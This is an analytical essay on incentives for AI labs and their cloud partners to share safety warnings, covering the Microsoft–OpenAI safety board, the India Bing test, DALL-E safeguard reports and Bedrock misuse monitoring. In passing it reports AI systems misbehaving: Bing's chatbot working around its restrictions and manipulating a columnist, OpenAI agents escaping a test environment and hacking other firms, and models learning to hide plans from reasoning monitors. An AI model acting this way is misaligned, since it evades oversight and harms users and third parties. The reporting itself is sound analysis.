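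Warning a rival benefits a firm only if sharing makes customers more willing to buy the rival's product. If sharing puts customers off, neither firm shares anything. Exchanging warnings about AI agents could make businesses trust agents more, because labs are cooperating, or less, because they hear about more dangers. Even when sharing increases demand, Gal-Or and Ghose found that firms share less than would be best for society.

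Sharing is also less attractive if it lowers a rival's cost of serving each customer, because the rival can then cut its prices. This is a particular problem for AI safeguards such as filters, which may have to check every message. A lab that explains how to run a filter at half the cost also helps its rival sell a cheaper service. Warning the rival that a certain attack works does not have this drawback.

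The main difference between the two models is that Gordon and colleagues considered only the cost of security, while Gal-Or and Ghose also considered its effect on sales. Neither group tested its predictions against data on what firms shared, so competition may encourage openness, but this has not been established.

### When a warning shows who is ahead

Some warnings, such as test results from an unreleased model, also reveal to a rival how far a lab has progressed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For example, a team that knows it is just behind can see that skipping a safety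 test might put it in front.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, rather than on the level of risk or their attitude to it. This suggests that telling a struggling competitor about a danger may not be enough to make it slow down, although people playing a simplified game face much weaker consequences than a lab's managers.

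Knowing about a rival's progress can also make a race safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines firms that try to limit the pace of AI development together, when each can see what its rival has built only after a delay. A longer delay makes breaking the arrangement more tempting, because a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. Information about progress therefore helps firms hold each other to an agreement, though it may give them a reason to cut corners if they have no agreement.

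*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If labs hide everything, they will also hide dangers they could describe without revealing their progress. A lab can share a jailbreak that works on a released model, for example, without revealing much about what it will release next.

### Does one lab's accident hurt the others?

A company has much more reason to warn a rival if an accident at the rival would hurt the whole industry. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark called this a "shared downside". Their example was the nuclear industry, which set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute evaluates power plants and shares the results within the industry.

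Another argument is that AI customers respond differently to safety failures than to ordinary ones. If ChatGPT can't complete a task, a customer can try Claude and see straight away whether it does better. But if ChatGPT blackmails a customer, Anthropic can't easily show that Claude is safer, because such failures are rare, and the customer may stop using AI agents altogether. A large enough catastrophe could leave no customers to win over. On this view, labs should be more willing to share safety research than research that makes models more capable, though they will still invest too little in it because much of the benefit goes to their competitors.

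Some safety work makes a product visibly better. A chatbot that refuses a harmless medical question is as unhelpful as one that can't answer it, and customers can compare refusals just as they compare other abilities. A lab that shared its more precise filter would lose a selling point. But safety research now covers much more than refusals, and customers can't easily compare how two agents will behave in a rare emergency.

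An accident involving one company's self-driving car can disrupt other companies' work or leave them free to expand. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Toyota suspended its own tests on American public roads. In 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its competitor Waymo kept operating and later expanded, while General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. The state had accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which made it easier to treat the accident as one company's failure.

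In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this as one of several disclosures that had increased pressure for government intervention. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Such a framework would also affect OpenAI's competitors, which gave them a reason to care about OpenAI's failures. But the petition is weak evidence of commercial harm, since many people inside the labs wanted the slowdown.

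These cases do not establish how large S and G usually are. They suggest S is larger when outsiders see an accident as a problem with the technology, and G is larger when they blame one company and can easily switch to another. A lab that has spent years telling customers it is safer than its rivals may expect outsiders to blame only the rival and switch easily, even when they would see a serious accident as a problem with the technology.

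### Why self-driving car companies keep crash data

Interviews with people who handle safety data show how much a company may think it has to lose by sharing it. In 2023, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues asked twelve practitioners from different companies working on autonomous vehicles why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires (*My Precious Crash Data*, 2025).

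The practitioners agreed that sharing would be useful. One complained about the waste of so many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data. They did not think privacy ruled out sharing, because companies already blur faces and could do more to protect people's identities. They also thought the technical difficulties could be overcome.

They worried more about what the records would reveal. Crash data can show where a company's cars fail, how its sensors and machine-learning systems work, and what its unreleased prototypes can do. It can also show how a company defines and finds dangerous events. One engineer's team, for example, looked for people lying on the ground as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. Some records could also raise questions about who was legally responsible for an accident.

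Companies also spend heavily on finding the few important moments in enormous amounts of driving data, and some buy specialised tools, hire contractors or acquire start-ups to do it. The practitioners therefore saw what they learned from the data as a competitive asset, even though they regarded road safety as a public good. Sandhaus said in Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how they could* that the "core of AV market competition involves who has that crash data". A company that has the data can more easily train its cars not to repeat the mistakes that led to the crashes.

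In the inequality, C is high because one dataset reveals so much and the recipient can use it to build a better product. The return is also uncertain, because none of the practitioners reported using outside safety-critical data to design their vehicles, and a company that releases its own data can't count on competitors to do the same.

The study's twelve participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and the study did not compare companies that shared a lot with companies that shared little. It shows what people in the industry believed about the disadvantages of sharing, but not how much more they would share if those disadvantages were smaller.

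The comparison with AI also works better for some kinds of information than for others. A jailbreak report may fit on a page and reveal little about how its finder builds models. A large collection of failed conversations, labelled and sorted for training, is much more like crash data. Labs are likely to guard such collections closely even if they are willing to send individual warnings.

Sandhaus and colleagues proposed a shared virtual platform where companies could add crash-prone road scenarios without revealing the machine-learning models their cars use to handle them. AI labs could similarly share a test that exposes a dangerous behaviour, while keeping private their models' scores and the training data they used to correct the behaviour.

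## What happened to safety warnings between Microsoft and OpenAI?

Microsoft and OpenAI had more reason to warn each other than rival makers of self-driving cars did, because both sold products built on the same models. They set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review those models. According to Microsoft's statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff documented the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The process dated from 2021, and after each joint review Microsoft did its own review of the finished product. OpenAI wrote in its own statement for the summit that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold.

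The companies did share findings. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Chambers that Microsoft received a new OpenAI model in the summer of 2022 and immediately had a group of testers probe it. Their findings helped Microsoft plan safeguards for combining the model with web search, and helped OpenAI make the model safer. Crampton was speaking for a company with a product to promote, but both firms gained from this exchange and neither had to give up much. Within months, however, Microsoft was testing a version of the model on the public.

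### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The test included an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023.

Some users in India noticed Bing's chatbot behaving strangely before its wider launch in February 2023. On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled what other users saw after the launch. The post does not show that GPT-4 was responsible, and a Microsoft spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Beta Busted* described Sydney as an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models. Microsoft still had a public complaint about its chatbot more than two months before the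 wider launch.

The missing approval became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Kokotajlo said he had been told that the safety board learned of the test from reports of Bing's odd behaviour, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but Microsoft later confirmed that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places this confirmation after The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026, but the Times reported it in 2024.

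OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the safety board, also heard about the test by accident. According to the New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "just kind of completely ignored".

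The accounts disagree about what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand:

- Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation has OpenAI advising against the test and Microsoft going ahead anyway. It adds that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the deployment at the time, which is hard to square with the advice unless lower-level staff gave it or the managers thought Microsoft had listened.
- thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, summarises a 2025 account by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal and writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test. That would make the missing approval partly OpenAI's decision.
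- Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* draws on the same Journal account, but blames Microsoft for the release and Altman only for keeping quiet about it at the directors' meeting.

The word "allowed" is the least supported part of the story because it appears in only one of the two summaries of Hagey's account. Microsoft lacked the safety board's approval in all three accounts, and none mentions Altman telling the directors.

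Accounts also differ on whose board it was. Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the India test in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a business. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony and calls the body "the company's" Deployment Safety Board, meaning OpenAI's. The phrase is probably shorthand, since both companies called the board joint in 2023 and Hagey's account does too. However, Shaw told the Times that "a predecessor" to the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023, so the board may have been less settled in 2022 than Microsoft's statement for the summit suggested.

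Whether the board was joint or OpenAI's own matters because Microsoft would have broken its own rule in the first case and a supplier's rule in the second. Campbell was more concerned about the precedent than about the test itself. She testified that the model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed safety processes that people reliably followed as the technology became more powerful. In reply, OpenAI's lawyers went beyond the test in India and got Campbell to agree that building very advanced AI probably required a lot of money and that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own lab, xAI. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The case concerned OpenAI's founding mission, so the verdict does not settle who knew about the test.

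Rivalry between the partners is a poor explanation for either of the two failures to pass on information. Microsoft did not submit the model to the board, but skipping the review gave it no obvious advantage over OpenAI, which already knew what its own model could do. Microsoft gained time and data from real users. Yusuf Mehdi, who ran its consumer marketing, defended that approach a few months later, saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Microsoft was in a hurry mainly because it wanted to take search users from Google.

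The other failure happened inside OpenAI, when Altman did not tell the directors. According to TechCrunch, he also failed to tell them about the decision to launch ChatGPT. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts Hagey's report that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, found that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays Farrow's account that Toner discovered this by asking for the paperwork.

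A similar dispute arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said the model did not need a deployment safety review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. In Hagey's account, Altman attributed this view to OpenAI's legal department, but the company's top lawyer denied saying this. thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, thought skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself. But a joint board can catch dangers only in the models that managers send to it, and OpenAI's managers disagreed about which models to send.

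The directors briefly fired Altman in November 2023, and TechCrunch lists the India test among their reasons. McCauley told the court they had lost confidence in the information they were getting. Microsoft then worked to restore the previous arrangement, and the directors who opposed Altman left. Microsoft's large financial stake in OpenAI's stability therefore influenced who ran OpenAI, although rivalry had little to do with the original silence.

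### The warning about Bing

Before the wider launch, OpenAI urged Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without training it further, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI warned of the faults that users soon encountered. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* quotes the Journal as writing that it might take time to "minimise the inaccurate and strange responses".

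Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023 anyway. It argued with users, came up with ways around its restrictions and tried to persuade Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his marriage. In response, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, because the chatbot tended to behave erratically in long ones.

Microsoft failed to act on OpenAI's warning. It could hardly claim ignorance, since by its own account it had red-teamed the model with OpenAI, and its specialists had tested the application over several more rounds. It had also planned to release Bing in stages so that it could fix problems before most people had access. Microsoft's managers may have seen OpenAI's advice as an argument for a slower rollout, which they thought they already had. The Journal's report, as others relay it, leaves out who sent the warning, who received it and whether it included examples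 of bad conversations. A transcript of the chatbot threatening someone would have been much harder to overrule than a vague call for patience.

The partners were becoming rivals. Their sales teams sometimes pitched to the same customers, and Microsoft's researchers complained that they lacked direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it opened ChatGPT to the public, according to the Journal report as reposted by Telecomlive, and Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Launching the new Bing late would have let both ChatGPT and Google get further ahead.

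Rivalry could also have made the warning less believable. OpenAI had its own popular chatbot by early 2023 and would have benefited commercially from a delay to Bing, so a Microsoft manager could have suspected it of using safety as an excuse to ask for more time. None of the reports shows that anyone at Microsoft thought so. OpenAI also had an honest reason to ask for more training, because people would blame its model for Bing's behaviour.

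The commercial results gave Microsoft little reason to regret its choice. Bing's traffic rose by 15% at first, and people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in the first week. In terms of the earlier inequality, the embarrassment hurt Microsoft less than a delay might have. Microsoft made the decision mostly out of haste, which came from competition, mostly with Google and partly with OpenAI.

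If the safety board had to approve decisions by either company, as OpenAI's description implies, OpenAI's members should have been able to hold Bing back, and OpenAI would not have needed to rely on advice. Shaw's remark suggests that the board's predecessor approved the launch. Perhaps OpenAI's representatives thought the risk acceptable while colleagues did not, or they had a vote but no veto. It is unclear how the board settled disagreements.

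### Shane Jones and the image generator

In late 2023 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tried to warn OpenAI about its image generator, DALL-E 3. While testing the model in his spare time, he had found what he believed was a way around its safeguards that let people make violent and sexual images. He reported it to Microsoft, which offered the same model in its own products, including the tool later called Copilot Designer.

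Microsoft said it encouraged Jones to use OpenAI's reporting channel because the flaw concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders also passed his report to OpenAI. OpenAI said it received the report on December 1, investigated it immediately and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said its own teams also checked and found that the technique did not bypass the filters in any of its image products.

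Jones heard nothing that satisfied him. In mid-December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's directors to withdraw DALL-E 3. Microsoft's legal department told him to delete it, and he did. In January 2024, shortly after AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. The news site 404 Media traced some of the images to a group that used Microsoft's image tool. Jones saw this as an example of the abuse he had warned about, although nobody has shown that the group used his technique.

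In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's directors. He said he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, or at least to label it as unsuitable for children. CNBC reproduced some of his results, including images of demons and bloodied infants generated from the prompt "pro-choice". Within days of the report, Microsoft blocked that prompt and several others.

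Jones's original report evidently went from Microsoft to OpenAI, possibly twice, but the companies disagreed with him about what it showed. He and the companies may also have been talking about two different problems, a trick that bypasses a filter and a product that makes disturbing pictures in response to ordinary words. Microsoft's quick changes in March suggest that the second problem was real and that the company could have reduced it sooner.

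Rivalry does not explain this case either. Microsoft sent Jones to OpenAI partly because each company could treat the flaw as the other's to fix, which is a failure of process. An engineer who finds a flaw in a shared model needs one team to decide what to do about it and report back. The pressure to delete the letter suggests that the partners had a common interest, since both sold DALL-E 3 and would have lost business if Jones had persuaded the public that it was unsafe. Selling the same product can therefore lead partners to withhold warnings from the public, even though it also gives them a reason to warn each other.

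### The dispute over how o1 reasons

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem in a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI had trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and the training strengthens those that succeed. The technique was a large advance, and competitors wanted to know how it worked.

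The Information reported in March 2025 that Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's consumer AI division and its work on new models, had confronted OpenAI staff on a video call the previous autumn. Suleyman was angry that OpenAI would not give Microsoft documentation of how it had programmed o1 to think before answering. He told OpenAI employees, including Murati, that their company was not holding up its side of the partnership. The account relies on unnamed sources and does not establish what the contract required.

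Microsoft already had the right to use OpenAI's models, so the dispute was about know-how. With the documentation, Suleyman's team could have built its own reasoning model and relied less on OpenAI. Under the satellite makers' scheme, a training recipe is highly appropriable, meaning that a partner could easily use it for its own purposes, and a company doesn't need the recipe to sell a finished model through its cloud. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to refuse, and rivalry explains this dispute better than it explains any of the warnings.

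The missing documentation could still have mattered for safety. When OpenAI launched o1, it said it would hide the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. It also wrote that reading this reasoning might one day help people detect whether a model was trying to manipulate them. A company that hosts the model and wants to monitor it this way needs to know whether the training rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, because such training can teach a model to leave its real plans out of its reasoning. OpenAI could have answered that question without disclosing its full training method. The Information's account does not suggest that Suleyman was asking for safety reasons.

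### What the 2025 and 2026 agreements cover

A year later, the companies set clearer terms for such know-how. Their agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, 2025, divided Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) into two parts.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032. They include models that OpenAI builds after it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, but only "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to research IP, which the companies define as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", last through 2030 or until a panel of independent experts confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

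Research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. It excludes a model's architecture, its weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning it (training it further after the main training run). Microsoft keeps its rights to those. How OpenAI taught o1 to reason would probably count as a confidential method, so under the announced terms Microsoft had a right to at least some knowledge of that kind for a limited time.

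The announcement does not list safety information as a category. Because the contract is confidential, the following table relies on an interpretation of the public wording to sort the six kinds of safety information.

| Safety information | Where it seems to belong | What the public text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws and jailbreaks | Microsoft can look for them in the models it licenses | Whether OpenAI must report those it finds |
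| Threats from attackers | In neither category | Whether a separate security agreement covers them |
| Results on dangerous capabilities | Microsoft can test licensed models; OpenAI's testing methods may be research | Whether Microsoft gets OpenAI's results before a launch |
| Findings about misaligned behaviour | Models and products if Microsoft can offer the model; research if it is for internal use | Whether an explanation of the cause is research |
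| Incidents and near misses | The same division as for misaligned behaviour | Whether OpenAI must report incidents on its own services |
| Protective methods | Fine-tuning code is outside research; confidential training methods are inside it | Where filters and their training examples belong |

A right to use intellectual property is also different from a right to be warned about a danger. Microsoft may hold a model's weights and still not know that OpenAI's red team broke the model's safeguards the day before. Microsoft's own testers could find the same flaw, but that takes time and depends on their trying the right attack.

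Information about a single incident, such as GPT-4o's flattery, could be only partly classed as research. Microsoft is allowed to use the fine-tuning code, which might reveal the training signal that OpenAI had added, while the experiments that traced the flattery to that signal could count as research.

The two time limits could also leave Microsoft with models but without the knowledge needed to run them safely. If the panel confirmed in 2028 that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to confidential methods but keep its rights to new models for four more years. It could then be selling the most capable models OpenAI had ever built without the right to know how OpenAI made them. The guardrails might fill that gap if they required OpenAI to explain a model's dangers. But the companies have not said what the guardrails are, who decides whether they are appropriate, or whether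 they restrict OpenAI, Microsoft or both.

Other terms made the two companies more direct competitors. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and it could use OpenAI's intellectual property to do so within limits on computing power. OpenAI therefore has more to lose from a detailed explanation than it did in 2021. It also has reason to be careful because, under the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft shares information about a model's performance and responsible use with those who build on it, including its own model-building teams. This is good practice for safety, but a lab might worry about how widely its confidential findings would be shared. The framework does not settle what happens to material that OpenAI supplies in confidence.

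When OpenAI later announced new investors and partners, the two companies said in a joint statement, published by Microsoft, that the October terms still held. They amended those terms on April 27, 2026, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowing OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Under the terms both companies published, those products will still reach Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to, so Microsoft will usually need to know about a new model's faults before any other cloud provider does.

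The companies did not mention research IP, the expert panel or the safety guardrails in the April announcement, so those terms may be unchanged, revised or dropped. The only hint is that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress, which removes one of the panel's uses. The companies did not mention the Deployment Safety Board in either announcement, so the public cannot tell whether it still reviews models, or whether Microsoft would need the board's approval to repeat the test in India.

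## What changes when one partner is tied to several rival labs?

Microsoft's disputes with OpenAI involved only those two companies. Microsoft has since agreed to back Anthropic too, and Amazon, already Anthropic's partner, has also partnered with OpenAI. A lab that shares confidential information with Microsoft or Amazon now has to consider that the same company also works with a rival lab.

Suppose Anthropic explains to Amazon how it stopped Claude from helping with a certain kind of cyberattack. Amazon's engineers could use the method for Amazon's own Nova models, and they could also mention it to colleagues who work with OpenAI. The leak could be unintentional, because an engineer who has seen one lab solve a problem will remember the solution when another lab has the same problem. Anthropic therefore risks more by sharing the method than it would if Amazon had no other partner. But if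 attackers try the same trick on both labs' models, Amazon might notice before either lab does, and its warning could protect both.

The closest research is on venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, advise them and often sit on their boards. Many of these firms invest in competing companies.

### Surgical-device start-ups that shared an investor

In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) studied American start-ups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery, which is done through small incisions. Their sample included all 147 such firms that were founded between 1986 and 2007 and had venture capital, with 1,400 yearly observations in total. They measured innovation by the 734 approvals these firms received from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because a firm cannot sell a device in the United States without one. They counted two firms as competitors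 if both worked mainly in the same field, such as cardiology or urology, and as indirectly tied if the same investor had recently funded both.

In an average year, 53% of the firms shared an investor with a competitor. After controlling for age, location, funding, patents and other factors, the researchers estimated that going from no such ties to one reduced a firm's new products by 30%. The average firm introduced about one product every two years, so this amounts to roughly one fewer product every six years.

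They attributed the loss to leakage. Start-ups tell their investors about their designs and plans, usually without a confidentiality agreement. Investors make most of their money from a few very successful companies, so they may pass one company's ideas to another that looks more promising. The researchers interviewed 30 people in and around the industry, and one expert said that product designs and regulatory information leaked. The venture capitalists they spoke to all acknowledged that some investors back competitors, but denied that their own firms did.

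The loss depended heavily on the firm's position with the shared investor:

| Firm's position | Estimated change in new products from a first tie |
|---|---|
| Investor backed it before its competitors | 34% fewer |
| Investor funded it for fewer rounds than its competitors | 55% fewer |
| Investor funded it for more rounds than its competitors | Almost no change |
| Farther from the investor than its competitors | 56% fewer |
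| Nearer to the investor than its competitors | 21% more |
| Had a high-status investor | 43% fewer |
| Had no high-status investor | 22% fewer |

These figures suggest favouritism, since firms that the investor had reason to favour lost nothing or gained. The results for early backing and high status are less certain, because neither was significant when the researchers tested all the conditions together. A first tie was associated with 35% fewer products when the shared investors had a low reputation score and almost 80% fewer when they had a high one, although the researchers had expected investors with good reputations to be more careful.

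The 30% estimate also depends on how Pahnke and her colleagues counted ties. Because a few firms had very many, they added 0.01 to each firm's count, so that firms with no ties could be included, and took the logarithm. They reported that using a different constant made no substantive difference. On this scale, the step from zero ties to one is much larger than the step from one to two, so the same estimate implies a loss of only about 5% from a second tie. When they used the plain number of ties, the effect was not statistically significant. They concluded that the first tie causes most of the harm, which is plausible because a secret needs to reach only one competitor. The study is weak evidence that each further competitor makes matters worse.

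The researchers also did not observe any leaks directly. They did find that competitors cited each other's patents about four times as often after they came to share an investor, while firms that did not compete cited each other's just under three times as often. A comparison of matched firms showed an effect in the same direction as the main result, but it was significant only at the 10% level. Investors may also have chosen to back several firms in fields where new products were harder to develop.

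### Why sharing an investor can also help

Eldar and Grennan (2023) found in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* that start-ups generally benefited from sharing an investor. They used data on almost 15,000 American start-ups from 1995 to 2018 and looked for a factor that changed how often investors backed similar companies but didn't otherwise affect those companies' prospects.

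A legal rule bars directors from taking a business opportunity that belongs to their company. This made it risky for an investor to sit on the boards of two similar start-ups, since either might accuse the investor of giving an opportunity to the other. Between 2000 and 2016, Delaware and several other states allowed companies to waive the rule. Start-ups incorporated in those states then became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another company in their industry.

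Eldar and Grennan used this increase to estimate the effect of a shared investor. Start-ups with a shared investor raised about 1.14 more rounds of funding, in a sample where the median was two. They were 3.7 percentage points more likely to go public, which only about 6% of the sample did, and 12.5 points less likely to fail. They were also slightly more likely to be bought, though the evidence for this was weaker.

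The benefits seemed to come through venture capitalists who served as directors. Eldar and Grennan found little or no effect among start-ups without a venture capitalist on the board, and the strongest effects where the venture capitalist also sat on other start-ups' boards. Such a director can learn what works at one company and use it to advise another, or see which company is best placed to pursue an opportunity.

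The method assumes that the new laws affected start-ups only through their investors, which Eldar and Grennan could not prove. Shared investment may have been rising before the laws changed, and about two-thirds of the observations came from companies incorporated in Delaware. Eldar and Grennan also could not see which start-ups had adopted a waiver, and relied partly on a survey of 25 lawyers, most of whom called waivers standard.

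The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. A start-up might introduce fewer products but still raise more money and avoid failure. Eldar and Grennan cite research in which shared investors reduced duplicated work among drug companies. If an investor in two device makers persuades one to drop a project that the other is also pursuing, that firm will introduce fewer products but may spend its money better.

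The two studies also defined rivalry differently. Pahnke and her colleagues compared firms in the same narrow medical field, where one firm's design could directly help the other. Eldar and Grennan used broader industries, in which two companies might have complementary products and little reason to fear each other. Average outcomes may also improve when an investor helps three companies at the expense of a fourth, which then has good reason to stop sharing information. Eldar and Grennan looked for greater variation in the start-ups' outcomes and found none, but that does not rule out harm to particular firms.

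The result matters well beyond a few unusual investors. Jillian Grennan and Michelle Lowry report in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the share of start-ups with a common investor rose from under 10% in 1995 to over 50% in 2018.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell very similar products, so the narrow definition of competition fits them better. Amazon backed Anthropic first but has since promised OpenAI far more money. If labs were like device makers, Anthropic would have told Amazon a lot before it had reason to worry, and Amazon would now have more reason to favour OpenAI. Microsoft backed OpenAI first and still has much more invested there than in Anthropic, so the two conditions, the order and size of the investments, point in opposite directions. The comparison is loose, partly because the device study measured commitment by the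 number of funding rounds, not the amount invested.

The labs are also better able to protect themselves than small device makers were, and their cloud investors have less say in how they are run. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic carry little formal power, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI. That may limit leaks, but it also removes the channel through which Eldar and Grennan think start-ups benefited. Venture capitalists don't usually make surgical devices, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all make AI models, so a lab has to worry about its partner using a secret as well as passing it on.

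Both studies are about commercial success, and neither measured whether an investor who learned of a dangerous fault at one company warned another. The regulatory information in the device study comes closest to safety information, because the FDA examines whether devices are safe, but the interviewees valued it as a way to win approval.

### What a cloud host sees of misuse

A cloud host can see misuse that an ordinary investor can't. On Bedrock, Amazon's catalogue of models, customers send requests to Claude through Amazon's systems. The host can therefore see when an account behaves suspiciously, and if it keeps the requests, it can study how an attack works. Whether the model's maker learns of the attack depends on what the host shares.

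For years Amazon sold Bedrock partly on the promise that it would share very little customer data with the makers of the models. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the service did not store customers' inputs and outputs, share them with those makers or use them for training. It used an automated system to look for abuse.

The service terms that AWS published in May 2026 allowed that system to look for breaches of a model maker's rules as well as Amazon's own. They also allowed Amazon to tell the maker how a customer used its model, but not to share the customer's content. Amazon could presumably tell Anthropic that an account had repeatedly tried to misuse Claude, but this clause would not let it send the jailbreak itself, because a jailbreak is something a customer types. The clause also does not cover warning OpenAI about an attack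 on Claude. The same terms barred makers from accessing versions of their models that customers had customised, so Anthropic could not inspect a customised Claude for dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic changed the arrangement in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To use either model on Bedrock, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have people review some of them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the data to catch new attacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic says its retention rule also applied to Fable 5 on Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

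Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company could not simply check each conversation and then delete it. Attackers can divide a task among many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks dangerous, and the use of stolen passwords is hard to spot without a record of normal use. Someone therefore has to keep the data long enough to make these comparisons.

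This reasoning also applies across labs. An attacker could ask Claude to find a weakness in a company's software and a different model to write the code that exploits it. Each lab would see only half of the attack, while a host that served both models, such as Amazon, could see all of it. But Amazon would need to compare traffic to the two models, and its public terms do not commit it to doing so.

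Many customers disliked the new requirement because they had chosen Bedrock to keep their data away from model makers. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's entire value was as "the neutral place between companies and model providers". InfoQ also quotes a German user who called the change "a deal breaker". These customers objected to Amazon telling a lab too much about them, which differs from a lab's worry that Amazon will reveal too much about the lab to a rival.

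By September, customers had more choice about who saw their data. For Fable 5.1, AWS no longer required customers to share their data with Anthropic. They still had to accept review by Amazon staff, but the data stayed in Amazon's systems. Amazon and Anthropic also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems look for misuse and send any alerts to the customer.

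| Model or arrangement on Bedrock | Who keeps prompts and answers | Who reviews suspected misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models before Fable 5 | Nobody, by default | Amazon's automated system |
| Fable 5 at its June launch | Amazon and Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic's staff |
| Fable 5.1 from September | Amazon, for up to 30 days | Amazon's staff |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Automated systems, then the customer's staff |

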